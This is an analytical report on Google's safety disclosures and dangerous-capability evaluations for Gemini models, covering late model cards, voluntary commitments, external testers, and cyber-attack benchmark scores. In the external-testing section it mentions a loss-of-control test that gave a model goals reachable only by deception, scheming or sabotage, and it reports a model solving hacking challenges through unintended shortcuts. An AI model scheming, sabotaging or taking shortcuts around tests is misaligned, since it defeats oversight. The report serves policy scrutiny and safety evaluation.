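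The comparisons still contain some findings about Gemini 2.0. On CBRN, Google found that 2.5 Pro gave more detailed answers, but people could already have gotten many of the same concepts from 2.0 by asking follow-up questions, and sometimes with a single prompt. Google also concluded that no current Gemini model consistently or completely helped someone through the key bottleneck stages of making a weapon. This was reassuring about 2.0, but Google published it half a year after releasing the first 2.0 model.

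Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 11 of the 13 medium hacking challenges, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had solved four. Google reported that Gemini models had largely mastered the easy and medium challenges and that scores had hardly changed between 2.0 and 2.5, so the 2.0 models must have solved close to 11 as well. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come between 1.5 Pro and 2.0, where the public record has a gap. Better agents or more attempts could explain part of it, since Google ran between 5 and 30 attempts per challenge for the later results.

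General benchmarks showed little sign of such a rise. In the model card, 2.0 Flash scored 60.1 per cent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions written by experts, against 59.1 per cent for 1.5 Pro. On a coding benchmark, the scores were 34.5 and 34.2 per cent. These numbers support the view that Flash was a modest step and that its missing results mattered little. But general scores can miss changes in a specific skill, which is why Google has dangerous capability tests, and the stronger 2.0 Pro may have gained more than Flash.

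Outside groups also tested 2.0 Pro. Google said its external testing programme focuses on the most capable models with the largest jumps in ability, so it had not covered the Flash models. The cyber findings Google published from that programme compare 2.5 Pro with 1.5 Pro and leave out the 2.0 generation.

All of these scores are now out of date. Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed both generations on the older hacking challenges, solving 74 easy, 11 medium and 1 hard, and did clearly better than 2.0 on the key skills benchmark. Newer models have since outperformed 2.5 Pro.

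### Model families and experimental releases

One of the two reasons Google gave for publishing when it did was that it writes a full technical report only once per model family. In the 2.0 Flash card, it promised such a report and separate reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences". The 2.0 family never got its own technical report, because Google covered 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite in the report on 2.5. Google wrote in the May 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview that the next technical report would come once the 2.5 models were generally available, so the 2.0 results had to wait for that release. The first separate safety report came in November 2025, for Gemini 3 Pro, seven months after the 2.0 Flash card. Google might reasonably count research papers such as the one from March 2025 as dangerous capability reports, but each covered a single domain.

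The other reason was that some releases were "experimental". In April 2025, Google's head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that 2.5 Pro had no model card because Google considered it an experimental release. This account comes from *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns against the race to build stronger AI.

Google's rules make a similar distinction. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 2.0, requires an approved safety case before a model that has reached a CCL enters "general availability", meaning public release for production use without significant restrictions. An early version may change before the final release, so results for it could soon be out of date. But anyone could use 2.5 Pro Experimental for free from its first day, and a harmful ability is just as useful to an attacker when the model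 is labelled experimental. Fortune reported that this is why, during the 2025 protests, British lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible.

Google most likely had framework results for 2.0 Flash and chose to publish them later, as part of a larger report. It listed the framework evaluations among those it had carried out, so a lack of testing doesn't seem to explain why the model card contained no framework results. The experimental label can't explain it either, whatever its merits for 2.5 Pro, because 2.0 Flash was generally available for ten weeks before it had a card.

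### What became of the intervals

Version 2.0 of the framework was published eight and a half months after version 1.0, long enough for two rounds of testing under the three-month rule if fine-tuning continued throughout. Mowshowitz considered three months reasonable for the time being, because Google kept improving its models without announcing each change. Nobody outside Google can check whether it followed the three-month rule. Outsiders can't check the sixfold rule either, because the Gemini 2.0 Flash model card lists the type of chip used in training but not the amount of computing.

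Google did not technically break the schedule, because the intervals were only a goal and the framework was not due to be fully working until early 2025. On 4 February 2025, Google announced that it had implemented the framework. It also dropped both intervals in version 2.0, under which it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly" and to test any of them that might show an exceptional increase in capabilities.

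One argument for the change is that a fixed interval can be too long when progress speeds up. Version 2.0 allowed Google to test more often or move an alert threshold if the safety margin became too small. But version 1.0 gave the margin a stated size, so outsiders could at least ask whether a new model had exceeded it. The word "regularly" in version 2.0 gives them no number to check a model against.

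Version 2.0 of the framework also removed the autonomy domain, where Gemini 1.5 Pro had made some of its clearest progress. Google explained that the new section on deceptive alignment covered most of the advanced risk, and that misuse of autonomous models would not require stronger deployment safeguards.

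## Gemini 2.5 Pro: a model released before its safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without any safety document. It published the first model card 22 days after the release, the first dangerous capability results after 34 days, and the technical report after 84 days. Critics complained that Google had published late, disclosed too little, and would not say who outside the company had tested the model. Google denied that it had broken any promise.

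### From the release to the technical report

| Date in 2025 | Days since release | Publication | Dangerous capability content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | 8 | Statement to Fortune | None |
| 16 April | 22 | First model card | Mention of framework tests, no results |
| 28 April | 34 | Expanded model card | Results of specific tests |
| 9 May | 45 | Model card covering a second preview | Verdicts on seven CCLs, with scores |
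| 17 June | 84 | Technical report | Newer scores, test settings, outside testing |

On 2 April, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before releasing it and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". Google had still not published a model card a week later, when Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported the statement in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*.

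The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 16 April, was six pages long by Fortune's count and eight by TIME's. It reported how well the model did at mathematics and compared its rate of breaking content rules with Gemini 1.5 Pro's. It also listed evaluations under Google's Frontier Safety Framework among the tests Google had carried out, but gave no results from them, so readers could not tell whether the model could break into a computer system or help someone make a weapon.

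Google also promised in that card to publish reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences, including one coming soon". No separate report on Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have appeared. Google instead put the results in the model card, which it expanded on 28 April, according to TIME. By 9 May, it had removed the promise from the card. The closest thing to a separate report was a research paper by Phuong and colleagues on tests for stealth and situational awareness, which covered only one of the framework's four domains. Google could fairly argue that the results came soon, since they took only twelve days, but expanding a model card does not fulfil a promise to publish regular reports.

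The 9 May version of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* has 17 pages, about half of them on the framework. Google concluded that the model had reached none of the seven CCLs, although it had passed an alert threshold for cyberattacks. The card also covered a second preview of the model, which Google had released on 6 May, "a couple of weeks early", so that developers could have it sooner. Google repeated only some of the cyber tests on the second preview. For everything else, it relied on results from the March version of the model, reasoning that if a model had stayed below the alert thresholds, its successor six weeks later was unlikely to have reached a CCL.

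The technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, is dated 17 June. Google's verdict covers versions "up to version 06-17", and Google mentions a final candidate that "went to GA", so general availability came on or about the same day. The Decoder had reported that Google planned to turn an earlier preview into the stable version within weeks. Google's documents don't support the claim made in August by Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, that the longer report came out in late June, months after the full version. The confusion may come from the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Model Card* (2025), which Google updated on 27 June to refer readers to the technical report.

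### What Google had promised

Critics relied mainly on two sets of voluntary commitments. Google and six other companies agreed to the first at the White House in July 2023. Ee and O'Brien note in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that these commitments explicitly target frontier models, meaning models stronger than those already on the market. According to a summary by SSTI, an American non-profit that follows science and technology policy, the companies "will publish reports for all new significant model public releases". Nolan and Kahn quote a further passage, which says the reports should cover safety evaluations, including those for dangerous capabilities to the extent that they can be responsibly disclosed.

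This duty has no deadline, but it applies to public releases, and the sentence makes no exception for previews or experiments. Google had advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so it could hardly argue that the model was too weak to count. The most natural reading is that Google owed the public a report on the March release but had not said when it would deliver one. On that reading, a delay of three weeks or even three months doesn't break the wording of the commitment, but it defeats much of the purpose, because people were already using the model while waiting for information about its risks.

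A G7 code of conduct that Google accepted in October 2023 contains a similar duty to report on capabilities and limitations. The passage Nolan and Kahn quote has no deadline either.

The second set is the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the UK government published on 21 May 2024. TIME and Nolan both put the summit in February. In paragraph VII, companies promise "public transparency" about how they carry out the commitments. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. In paragraph VIII, they promise to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" are involved in assessing risks.

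Neither paragraph sets a deadline for publication, but the Seoul commitments do set one for testing. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) quotes them as saying that companies are to conduct safety tests "before deploying" a model. Google therefore had to finish the necessary tests by 25 March if a free public preview counts as deployment, or by June if only general availability does, even if it was free to publish the results later.

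Critics also cited the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), in which companies commit to internal and external red-teaming, where testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour, for "all major public releases of new models within scope". The Seoul commitments are weaker on outside testing, since companies only have to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all".

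### Had Google finished testing?

Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, told Fortune that companies unable to keep their most basic transparency promises were "releasing models too quickly". Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, said nobody would accept a car or aircraft maker that released a product first and looked into its safety later.

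Google replied that it had looked into safety before the release and that only the documentation was late. Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, gave the fullest reply on 3 April, in the TechCrunch interview in which she called the model experimental. According to TIME, she said that Google had already run safety tests. She also said that it released experimental models in a limited way, collected feedback, improved them and published a model card when they were ready for production. But this release was hardly limited, since Google had given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users days earlier, explaining on X that it wanted to get it "into more people's hands asap".

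*Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that Bankston saw two possible explanations for the lack of dangerous capability results in the first model card. Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, and might still not have finished them when the card came out. Or it might have finished them but adopted a policy of withholding the results until all its users had the model. The second explanation is less likely, at least in that form, because free users already had the model, according to TIME. Google could still have been waiting for the production release, as Doshi had said. A spokesperson called any suggestion that Google had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate".

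Google's documents give mixed evidence on whether it had finished the dangerous capability tests by 25 March. In April, it wrote that it had run a range of evaluations "prior to release" and listed the framework evaluations among them. In the May version, it removed "prior to release" and mentioned the framework evaluations separately, after the list. It also wrote that the results for Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that the next generation would probably stay below the CCLs. Google would not have needed that inference at launch if it already had full results for 2.5 Pro.

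The April statement to Fortune also leaves unclear whether Google ran the dangerous capability tests before release. The spokesperson said that the tests before release included "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". Assurance evaluations are tests by staff outside the team that develops the model. It is unclear whether they include the dangerous capability tests, because Google listed the two separately in the April card but covered both under one heading in June.

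Google seems very likely to have run substantial safety tests before the release, and it may have relied partly on the results for Gemini 2.0 when it judged the risk of severe harm. Version 2.0 of its framework allowed this because it did not require a new round of tests for every release. Google later found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached any CCL, which supported the inference from Gemini 2.0. But by March 2025 Google had published almost no dangerous capability results for Gemini 2.0, so outsiders could not check that inference at the time of the release.

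Google's next step up in ability was Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons for longer. For this mode, by contrast, Google said it was "taking extra time to conduct more frontier safety evaluations" before making it widely available.

Other companies had similar gaps. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same time Google took to publish its first card. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was not a frontier model, and xAI had published none for Grok 4 by late August, more than a month after the model's release. Google was not unusually slow by comparison, but that doesn't support its claim to have kept its own commitments. The June report did not make up for the delay, though Google did publish it when the model became generally available, as it had said it would.

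### From a thin card to a full report

Bankston also called the April card "meager" and noted that it lacked key results, such as how the model responded to attempts to trick it into giving instructions for biological weapons. Google replied by pointing to the technical report it planned for the whole model family. Bankston worried that Google might then publish no separate results for versions it had fine-tuned for purposes such as coding or cybersecurity, even though fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour considerably.

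Bankston's complaint about thin content was accurate when he made it on 17 April, but much less so by the end of the month. In the May version, Google defined each CCL and gave its verdict on each, with reasons. For CBRN, it reported multiple-choice scores and its experts' judgement. For cyberattacks, AI research and deceptive alignment, it reported how many challenges the model had solved or how its scores compared with people's. It also described how staff had used AI to help check the test runs for cheating and technical errors.

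Bankston's worry about later versions was partly justified. Google gave the second preview its own column in the summary of results, but the entry is "N/A" for every domain except cybersecurity. Google's reasoning about alert thresholds explains the omissions but doesn't show how much the new version had changed, and Google had promoted that version for its stronger coding.

The June report answered most of the complaint about thin content. Google now described the settings it had used to bring out the model's abilities in the hacking tests, which it had not done in May. The model could run commands and Python scripts, a simple program prompted it to plan and revise its plans, and it had between 10 and 50 attempts at each challenge, depending on the set. Google also warned that the comparison with Gemini 2.0 Pro on the key skills benchmark was not exact, because it had left five challenges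 out of the older model's results. For the AI research tasks, Google gave the time limits and the number of runs.

In its May model card, Google wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved an average of roughly 10 to 30 per cent of human expert performance on the AI research tasks. In June, it reported that the best runs scored between 50 and 125 per cent of the best human-written solutions. The difference doesn't show a month's progress, because the two figures measure different things and Google had tested newer versions by June. But someone who read only the May card would have had little idea that the model sometimes beat the best human solution.

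In June, Google still had not published the scores that would trigger its alerts, so readers could see whether a model had passed or missed a threshold but not by how much. It was also hard to tell which version of the model each result described. Google ran the stealth and situational awareness tests on the March version, gave key results for versions "up to" one dated 5 June, and applied its conclusions to the 17 June version, which became generally available. It did not list the tests it had repeated on the 17 June version.

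### Who outside Google had tested the model

Fortune asked Google in April whether the British AI Security Institute (AISI) or its American counterpart had evaluated Gemini 2.5 Pro. A Google spokesperson gave a statement but didn't answer the question, although Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute. Nolan and Kahn called this a potential breach of the promise made in Seoul to explain how outsiders are involved.

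Google did not mention outside testers in the first model card. In the expanded card, it mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them. Its May discussion of CBRN covers only internal results, even though Google's staff had left open-ended assessment of chemical weapons risks to the outside groups. Readers therefore had multiple-choice scores but no expert assessment of the model's help with chemical weapons.

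Google filled much of this gap in June with a section on external testing. The groups came from civil society and business, and Google paid them. They used the second preview for several weeks through AI Studio, Google's website for developers, and could turn its safety filters down or off, as other users of the site could. They had "black-box" access, meaning that they could send prompts and read the answers but not examine the model's inner workings. As in earlier rounds, each group designed its own tests:

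- For loss of control, one group gave the model goals that it could reach only by deception, scheming or sabotage. It found the model about as capable of scheming as others it had tested, and not capable enough to cause a catastrophe that way.
- For cyberattacks, testers built simulated company networks with realistic flaws and defences. They looked at whether the model could improve an attack and whether it could speed up the repetitive parts.
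- For chemical and biological weapons, experts in science and logistics played malicious actors and used the model to draw up a plan within set limits on time and resources. The model gave accurate details in some scenarios, but its steps were too general to enable an attack.
- For radiological and nuclear weapons, testers asked both broad single questions and longer series of questions on high-risk topics. The answers were accurate but not detailed enough to act on, though the group did not measure uplift.
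- For harm to society, testers examined radicalisation and threats to democracy, areas where Google had no matching tests of its own.

This largely answered the complaint about missing methods, at least in outline. But Google gave no scores from the outside tests and, as with Gemini 1.5 Pro, rated the severity of the findings itself. The tests also came too late to inform the March release, because the version the groups used was not public until 6 May, and they did not cover the final version. Google said it wanted early findings, which is a sensible aim for a company still improving a model, but the public had already been using Gemini 2.5 Pro for six weeks by 6 May.

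Google still did not name the groups in June. In August, it told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that AISI had received the model only after its release on 25 March. A spokesperson said that Google's models "undergo rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers" as part of the development process. In AISI's case, that is true only if development continues after a model's public release. A reader who did not know when AISI received the model would probably assume that AISI had tested it before the release.

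Paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments doesn't clearly require companies to name outside testers, so the June section, published twelve weeks after the release, probably satisfied it. Naming them is still useful because it lets readers judge a tester's expertise and independence, and ask the tester whether Google's summary is fair.

### The parliamentarians' letter

PauseAI UK, the British branch of the campaign group PauseAI, published its open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, on 29 August 2025. TIME and Nolan counted 60 parliamentarians among the signatories, and PauseAI UK now lists 63. They include the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. PauseAI volunteers had emailed their MPs to ask them to sign.

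The signatories accused Google of failing to honour the Seoul commitments and called the release "a troubling breach of trust". They cited paragraph VIII and made three demands:

- Google should treat a model as deployed once the public can use it.
- It should set a timeline for publishing safety reports on all future models.
- It should state, for each release, which government agencies and other outside groups test the model and exactly when.

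The letter's strongest point is about the preview. Its signatories argued that a model is deployed "in every meaningful sense" when anyone on the internet can use it, whatever the company calls it. That is hard to dispute if testing before deployment is meant to protect the public. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and a signatory, told TIME that companies should "not involve the public in experimentation".

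The letter's account of the documents was partly out of date. The signatories wrote that Google had published only a minimal model card a month after the release, without substantive detail about external evaluations. They were right about the external evaluations, but by 28 April the card contained detailed internal results. They also left out the June report, in which Google had described the external evaluations at some length. As of late August, Google had still published late and had not named the testers in any of these documents.

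Google replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments". It partly met the third demand for this model by naming testers to TIME, but it gave no testing dates beyond saying that AISI got access after the release. Google did not define deployment or give a timeline for future reports in the statements that TIME and Nolan published. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, said that his group had focused on Google because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and that other companies appeared to have broken their commitments too. He wanted regulation to replace the pledges, because "voluntary commitments are just not working".

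## The cyber alert, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to pass Google's alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1, the CCL for models that help people carry out high-impact cyberattacks. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro passed it later in 2025. Each time, Google concluded that the model had not reached the CCL itself. The alerts came mainly from one set of hacking challenges, the key skills benchmark, which Google DeepMind based on a study of what cyberattacks cost.

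### What an attack costs

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) makes a "cost collapse" argument, that the main danger is AI making the expensive steps of an attack cheaper. Finding a previously unknown software flaw (a "zero-day") can take an expert months, and such costs have kept many complex attacks out of reach of all but well-funded groups. If AI did most of that work, far more people could afford the attack. Automating a step that is already cheap for attackers changes little, so a high score on a hacking challenge doesn't show that real attacks will become easier.

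To find the steps that take attackers the most resources, the researchers first collected typical attacks, which they compare to the basket of goods used to measure inflation. They drew on databases of past incidents and more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. The basket contains seven kinds of attack: phishing, malware, denial of service (overloading a system with traffic), interception of communications, zero-day attacks, and two common attacks on websites, SQL injection and cross-site scripting.

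Ten of Google's offensive security experts then estimated the cost of thirteen real attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, NotPetya and SolarWinds. Each expert took two attacks and estimated how many days of work and how much money a hypothetical colleague of median skill would need to repeat each phase without AI. They gave ranges instead of single figures, and a second expert commented on each estimate or made a separate one. The researchers valued working time at $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10 per cent of an attack's total cost.

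| Phase | Average share of cost | Bottleneck in how many of the 13 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation (building the malicious program or exploit) | 36% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing or destroying data) | 18% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 10% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8% | 4 |
| Command and control (directing the compromised machines) | 6% | 3 |
| Installation | 3% | 2 |

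These shares limit how much AI can reduce the cost of an attack by making a single phase cheaper. If AI made weaponisation free and changed nothing else, an attack with these average shares would still cost 64 per cent as much as before. If it made the three most expensive phases free, the attack would still cost more than a quarter as much. To make the attack ten times cheaper, which was Google's standard for the CCL in early 2025, AI would have to remove nearly all the cost of the five most expensive phases.

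The estimates are rough. Leaving out SolarWinds alone lowers the average cost of the final phase from $525,000 to $16,500, and its share from 18 to 11 per cent. The experts also estimated costs for a skilled professional. An amateur may be unable to write the malicious program at all, so a model could help him far more than these shares suggest.

### The key skills benchmark

Rodriguez and colleagues chose 50 capture-the-flag challenges from the private library of Pattern Labs, an outside supplier, to test models on the bottlenecks. The challenges were not public, so a model was unlikely to have seen the solutions in training, which had been a concern with the older InterCode-CTF set. Some challenges require the model to find and exploit a flaw in a single machine or service. Others require it to avoid detection by security software or pursue a broader goal across a simulated network.

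Google DeepMind describes the benchmark as covering four skill areas:

- Reconnaissance: finding information and applying it to an attack.
- Tool development: writing software for cyber operations.
- Tool usage: using common and specialised tools for routine steps.
- Operational security: staying hidden during and after an operation.

The first model in the published results was an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had 30 turns per challenge and could run one command per turn. Rodriguez and colleagues reported that it solved 11 of the 50 challenges. It solved both trivial ones, which only check that a model can follow instructions, along with 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. Google counts 48 challenges in its reports on the 2.5 models, which matches the set without the two trivial ones.

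The researchers also broke the results down by skill, using slightly different groups from the four above. The success rate was 40 per cent for operational security, 30 per cent for developing malware, 11 per cent for gathering information and 6 per cent for exploiting vulnerabilities. They suggested that the model did best at operational security because those challenges depended less on long sequences of exact commands. In other challenges, it often used the wrong options, made up parameters, or got stuck trying small variations of an approach that had already failed.

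This profile was fairly reassuring given the cost estimates. The researchers considered evasion and operational security most useful during installation and command and control, which together make up less than a tenth of the average cost. The 30 per cent rate for malware is more worrying, because malware is part of weaponisation, the most expensive phase. The researchers concluded that current AI mainly let attackers work faster and on a larger scale, and that this model could not give them breakthrough capabilities. They also warned that most evaluations concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities and neglected evasion, where the model had done best.

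The original plan was to turn such results into a "cost differential score", an estimate of how much a model could disrupt the economics of an attack. Google's reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro give the number of challenges each model solved instead of this score, and Google's experts judge from that number how the model would affect an attacker's costs.

### The first alert

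When Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, its framework had two CCLs for cyberattacks. A model reached Cyber Autonomy Level 1 if it could drastically reduce the cost of complete attacks on organisations with limited security, for instance by automating them. It reached Cyber Uplift Level 1 if it could significantly assist with high-impact attacks, "resulting in overall cost/resource reductions of an order of magnitude or more". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) gives examples of high-impact attacks, such as stealing sensitive information from a well-defended organisation or large-scale disruption of critical national infrastructure.

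Google used a different set of challenges for each level. The autonomous cyber offence suite, which dated from the Gemini 1.0 evaluations, was relevant only to autonomy. Google explained in *Gemini 2.5* that a poor score on this suite could rule out full automation but not uplift, because the model might still speed up human attackers in phases the suite didn't cover. Google used the key skills benchmark as the proxy for uplift, reasoning that even partial automation of these skills could save an attacker resources.

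Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 7 of the 8 easy challenges, 14 of the 28 medium ones and 6 of the 12 hard ones. Google rates the hard challenges at the level of an experienced cybersecurity professional, and it called the model's aptitude for them "surprisingly high". The result passed the alert threshold. Google thought a revised model might reach the CCL within a few months, so it decided to test cyber capabilities more often and speed up its work on mitigations.

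Google said that Gemini 2.5 Pro itself had not reached the CCL because the model still struggled with many of the hard challenges, which Google considered the most representative of real attacks. The model had improved in several phases of an attack, but its abilities there were still limited. Google did not estimate how much money the model would save an attacker.

The conclusion was still reasonable under the tenfold standard. Even if the model had halved the cost of every phase, the whole attack would still have cost half as much as before. A model that fails half the hard challenges after dozens of attempts at each is unlikely to cut the cost of a sophisticated attack by nine tenths. The argument is weaker for an amateur, who might gain a great deal from a model that can do half of what a professional can.

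### Scores from Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 3 Pro

The table gives the scores as Google published them, in March, June, August and November 2025.

| Challenges | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Pro | 2.5 Deep Think | 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key skills, easy | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 | Not stated |
| Key skills, medium | 4 of 28 | 14 of 28 | 17 of 28 | Not stated |
| Key skills, hard | 1 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
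| Older suite, easy | Not stated | 74 of 76 | 73 of 76 | Retired |
| Older suite, medium | Not stated | 11 of 13 | 13 of 13 | Retired |
| Older suite, hard | Not stated | 1 of 13 | 3 of 13 | Retired |
| New end-to-end attacks | Not in use | Not in use | Not in use | 0 of 13 |

Deep Think is a stronger model than 2.5 Pro but appears to do worse on the hard key skills challenges, at least partly because the test changed. Between June and August, Google DeepMind made a few challenges more realistic, which also made them harder and lowered the scores of older models. On the revised set, it found that Deep Think improved on 2.5 Pro overall. Deep Think still met the alert threshold, but Google judged it to be below both cyber CCLs because it struggled with the hardest challenges.

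By November, Google had retired the older suite, which added little to what it learned from the key skills benchmark. It concentrated on the 12 hard key skills challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of them, two through shortcuts that the designers didn't intend. Google's experts read the transcripts and concluded that the shortcuts had made the challenges only slightly easier and that the model could probably have solved both in the intended way. Google therefore counted both solutions, which was the cautious choice. Without them, the score would be 9 of 12, still well above the 6 of 12 that Google gives for the 2.5 models.

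### How the number of attempts changes a score

A model solves a challenge if any one attempt succeeds, so extra attempts can greatly raise its benchmark score. This table assumes a 2 per cent chance of success per attempt on each of the 12 hard challenges.

| Attempts per challenge | Chance of solving one challenge | Expected score out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 2.2 |
| 50 | 64% | 7.6 |
| 75 | 78% | 9.4 |
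| 100 | 87% | 10.4 |

The same model could therefore score about 2 or about 10 without any change in its abilities. A model with a 20 per cent chance of solving a challenge on each attempt has an 89 per cent chance of solving it within ten attempts. Real challenges differ in difficulty, and the number of attempts matters much less when a challenge is very easy or very hard for the model, and not at all when the model cannot do the task.

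Google gave newer models more attempts so that it could detect rare successes on difficult tasks. The 2.0 models had 10 to 30 attempts per challenge, Deep Think had 50 on the hard challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro had 75. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google reported 30 to 50 attempts in its June report and 100 in its November report. Extra attempts may explain part of the rise from 2.0 to 2.5. They probably don't explain the rise from 2.5 Pro to 3 Pro, because 3 Pro had fewer attempts than the 100 listed for 2.5 Pro.

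The tools are a more serious problem for that comparison. Google gave only Gemini 3 Pro a web search tool, a tool for reading long files on Linux machines and a Python tool on Windows machines. It also let the model take more than the 40 steps per attempt allowed to other models. Google acknowledges that these changes prevent a strict comparison, but says it cares more about measuring the newest models accurately than about keeping the test the same. That is the right priority for deciding whether a model is safe to release, since an attacker would also use web search. But it makes it unclear how much of the increase from 6 to 11 came from the model and how much from the tools. Running 2.5 Pro again with the new tools would have answered this, but Google published no such result.

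Comparisons with other companies' models are weaker still. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out that developers have no common standard for the prompts, tools and other aids they give a model in capture-the-flag tests. A score of 11 out of 12 in Google's tests therefore can't be compared with a rival's score on different challenges with different tools.

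### From a tenfold saving to severe harm

Two months before it released Gemini 3 Pro, Google redefined the Cyber Uplift Level 1 CCL. Under version 2.0 of the framework, a model reached this level if its help made high-impact attacks at least ten times cheaper. Under version 3.0, a model reaches it if it helps with such attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". This is the only cyber CCL that Google assessed for Gemini 3 Pro, which received no separate verdict on autonomy.

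Expected harm depends on how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do, not only on what it costs the attacker. Suppose an attack costs $1 million and a model lowers the cost to $100,000. If the only groups interested in the attack can already afford $1 million, the saving may add little harm. Another model that lowers the cost only to $400,000 could add much more harm if this brings the attack within reach of fifty criminal gangs. The new definition could therefore be stricter or more lenient than the old one, depending on who the attackers are.

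Google argues that the new wording reflects real-world harm, while the old approach focused mainly on a model's capabilities in isolation. This is a sound reason, because making an attack much cheaper isn't a severe risk if nobody wants to carry it out. But outsiders find the new verdict much harder to check, because they would need to know how many attackers the model would help, how defenders would respond and how much damage counts as severe. The old threshold, a factor of ten, was also hard to measure, but critics could at least argue about whether a model had reached it. Google still uses the challenges to estimate how much a model reduces attackers' costs, but the Gemini 3 Pro report contains neither that estimate nor a calculation of the resulting harm.

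Other developers' thresholds are more concrete than Google's. In the Frontier Model Forum's January 2026 list of six companies' thresholds, one of Meta's is the automated compromise, from start to finish, of a company-sized network protected according to best practice. A model can reach OpenAI's "High" level by automating complete operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. Only Google's entry doesn't specify the attacker's skill, the target's defences or the technique.

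Because the definition changed, "CCL not reached" means that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short of a tenfold saving, but that Gemini 3 Pro fell short of severe additional harm. Google did not say whether Gemini 3 Pro reached the CCL under the old definition, but it said the model still met the alert threshold under the new framework.

### What thirteen failed attacks can show

With 11 of the 12 hard challenges solved, the original benchmark could barely distinguish a model at the alert threshold from one at the CCL. Google had expected this and had worked with the same supplier on a second set of 13 challenges, each simulating a complete attack. A model might have to do reconnaissance, exploit a vulnerability, map the network behind it and then exploit a second vulnerability. The new set covers all seven kinds of attack in the original basket. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13, and Google wrote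 that these preliminary results "confirm" that the model was below the CCL.

The model solved none of the 13 new challenges, which is strong evidence that it could not reliably complete attacks like these on its own. If it had 75 attempts at each challenge, as it did on the original ones, it failed 975 times. A model with even a 4 per cent chance of success per attempt would have had a 95 per cent chance of solving a given challenge at least once. Better tools or prompts might have produced an occasional success, but reliable success would still have been unlikely.

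The result is much weaker evidence about uplift. A model that completes the first three stages of a four-stage attack every time but always fails the fourth would score zero. But a criminal who can do the fourth stage himself could use the model for the other three and save most of the work. Cyber Uplift Level 1 covers this kind of help. Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly everything on the hard part of the key skills benchmark, Google's proxy for uplift.

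A good reply to this objection is that the original challenges mostly isolate one task, whereas a real attacker has to choose tasks, combine their results and recover from mistakes. If the model fails at every complete attack, its separate skills may help an attacker less than they seem to. The scoring rule also makes the original result look stronger than it is, since a model that succeeds once in 75 attempts isn't yet a dependable assistant. Google's cybersecurity experts reviewed the results before deciding on the CCL, so they could take these points into account.

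The strength of the reply depends on where in the 13 attacks the model failed. The case for uplift would be much stronger if it usually got stuck at the last stage than if it got stuck at the first, where it would probably save an attacker little work. Google published only the number of complete successes and said it hoped to give more details later.

The outside testers' findings are inconclusive. They found Gemini 2.5 Pro capable at cybersecurity tasks and markedly better than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Interim results for Deep Think showed abilities similar to earlier models. Gemini 3 Pro was faster than people at certain tasks, such as basic reverse engineering and well-defined uses of tools, but it had more difficulty with hard tasks. Google considered this consistent with its own results, though it gave no scores from the outside tests.

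The speed finding is some evidence of uplift, because an attacker who finishes routine work sooner can attack more targets. The finding about hard tasks supports Google's conclusion but is hard to reconcile with the result of 11 out of 12. The testers may have used harder tasks or allowed fewer attempts, and they tested an earlier version of the model.

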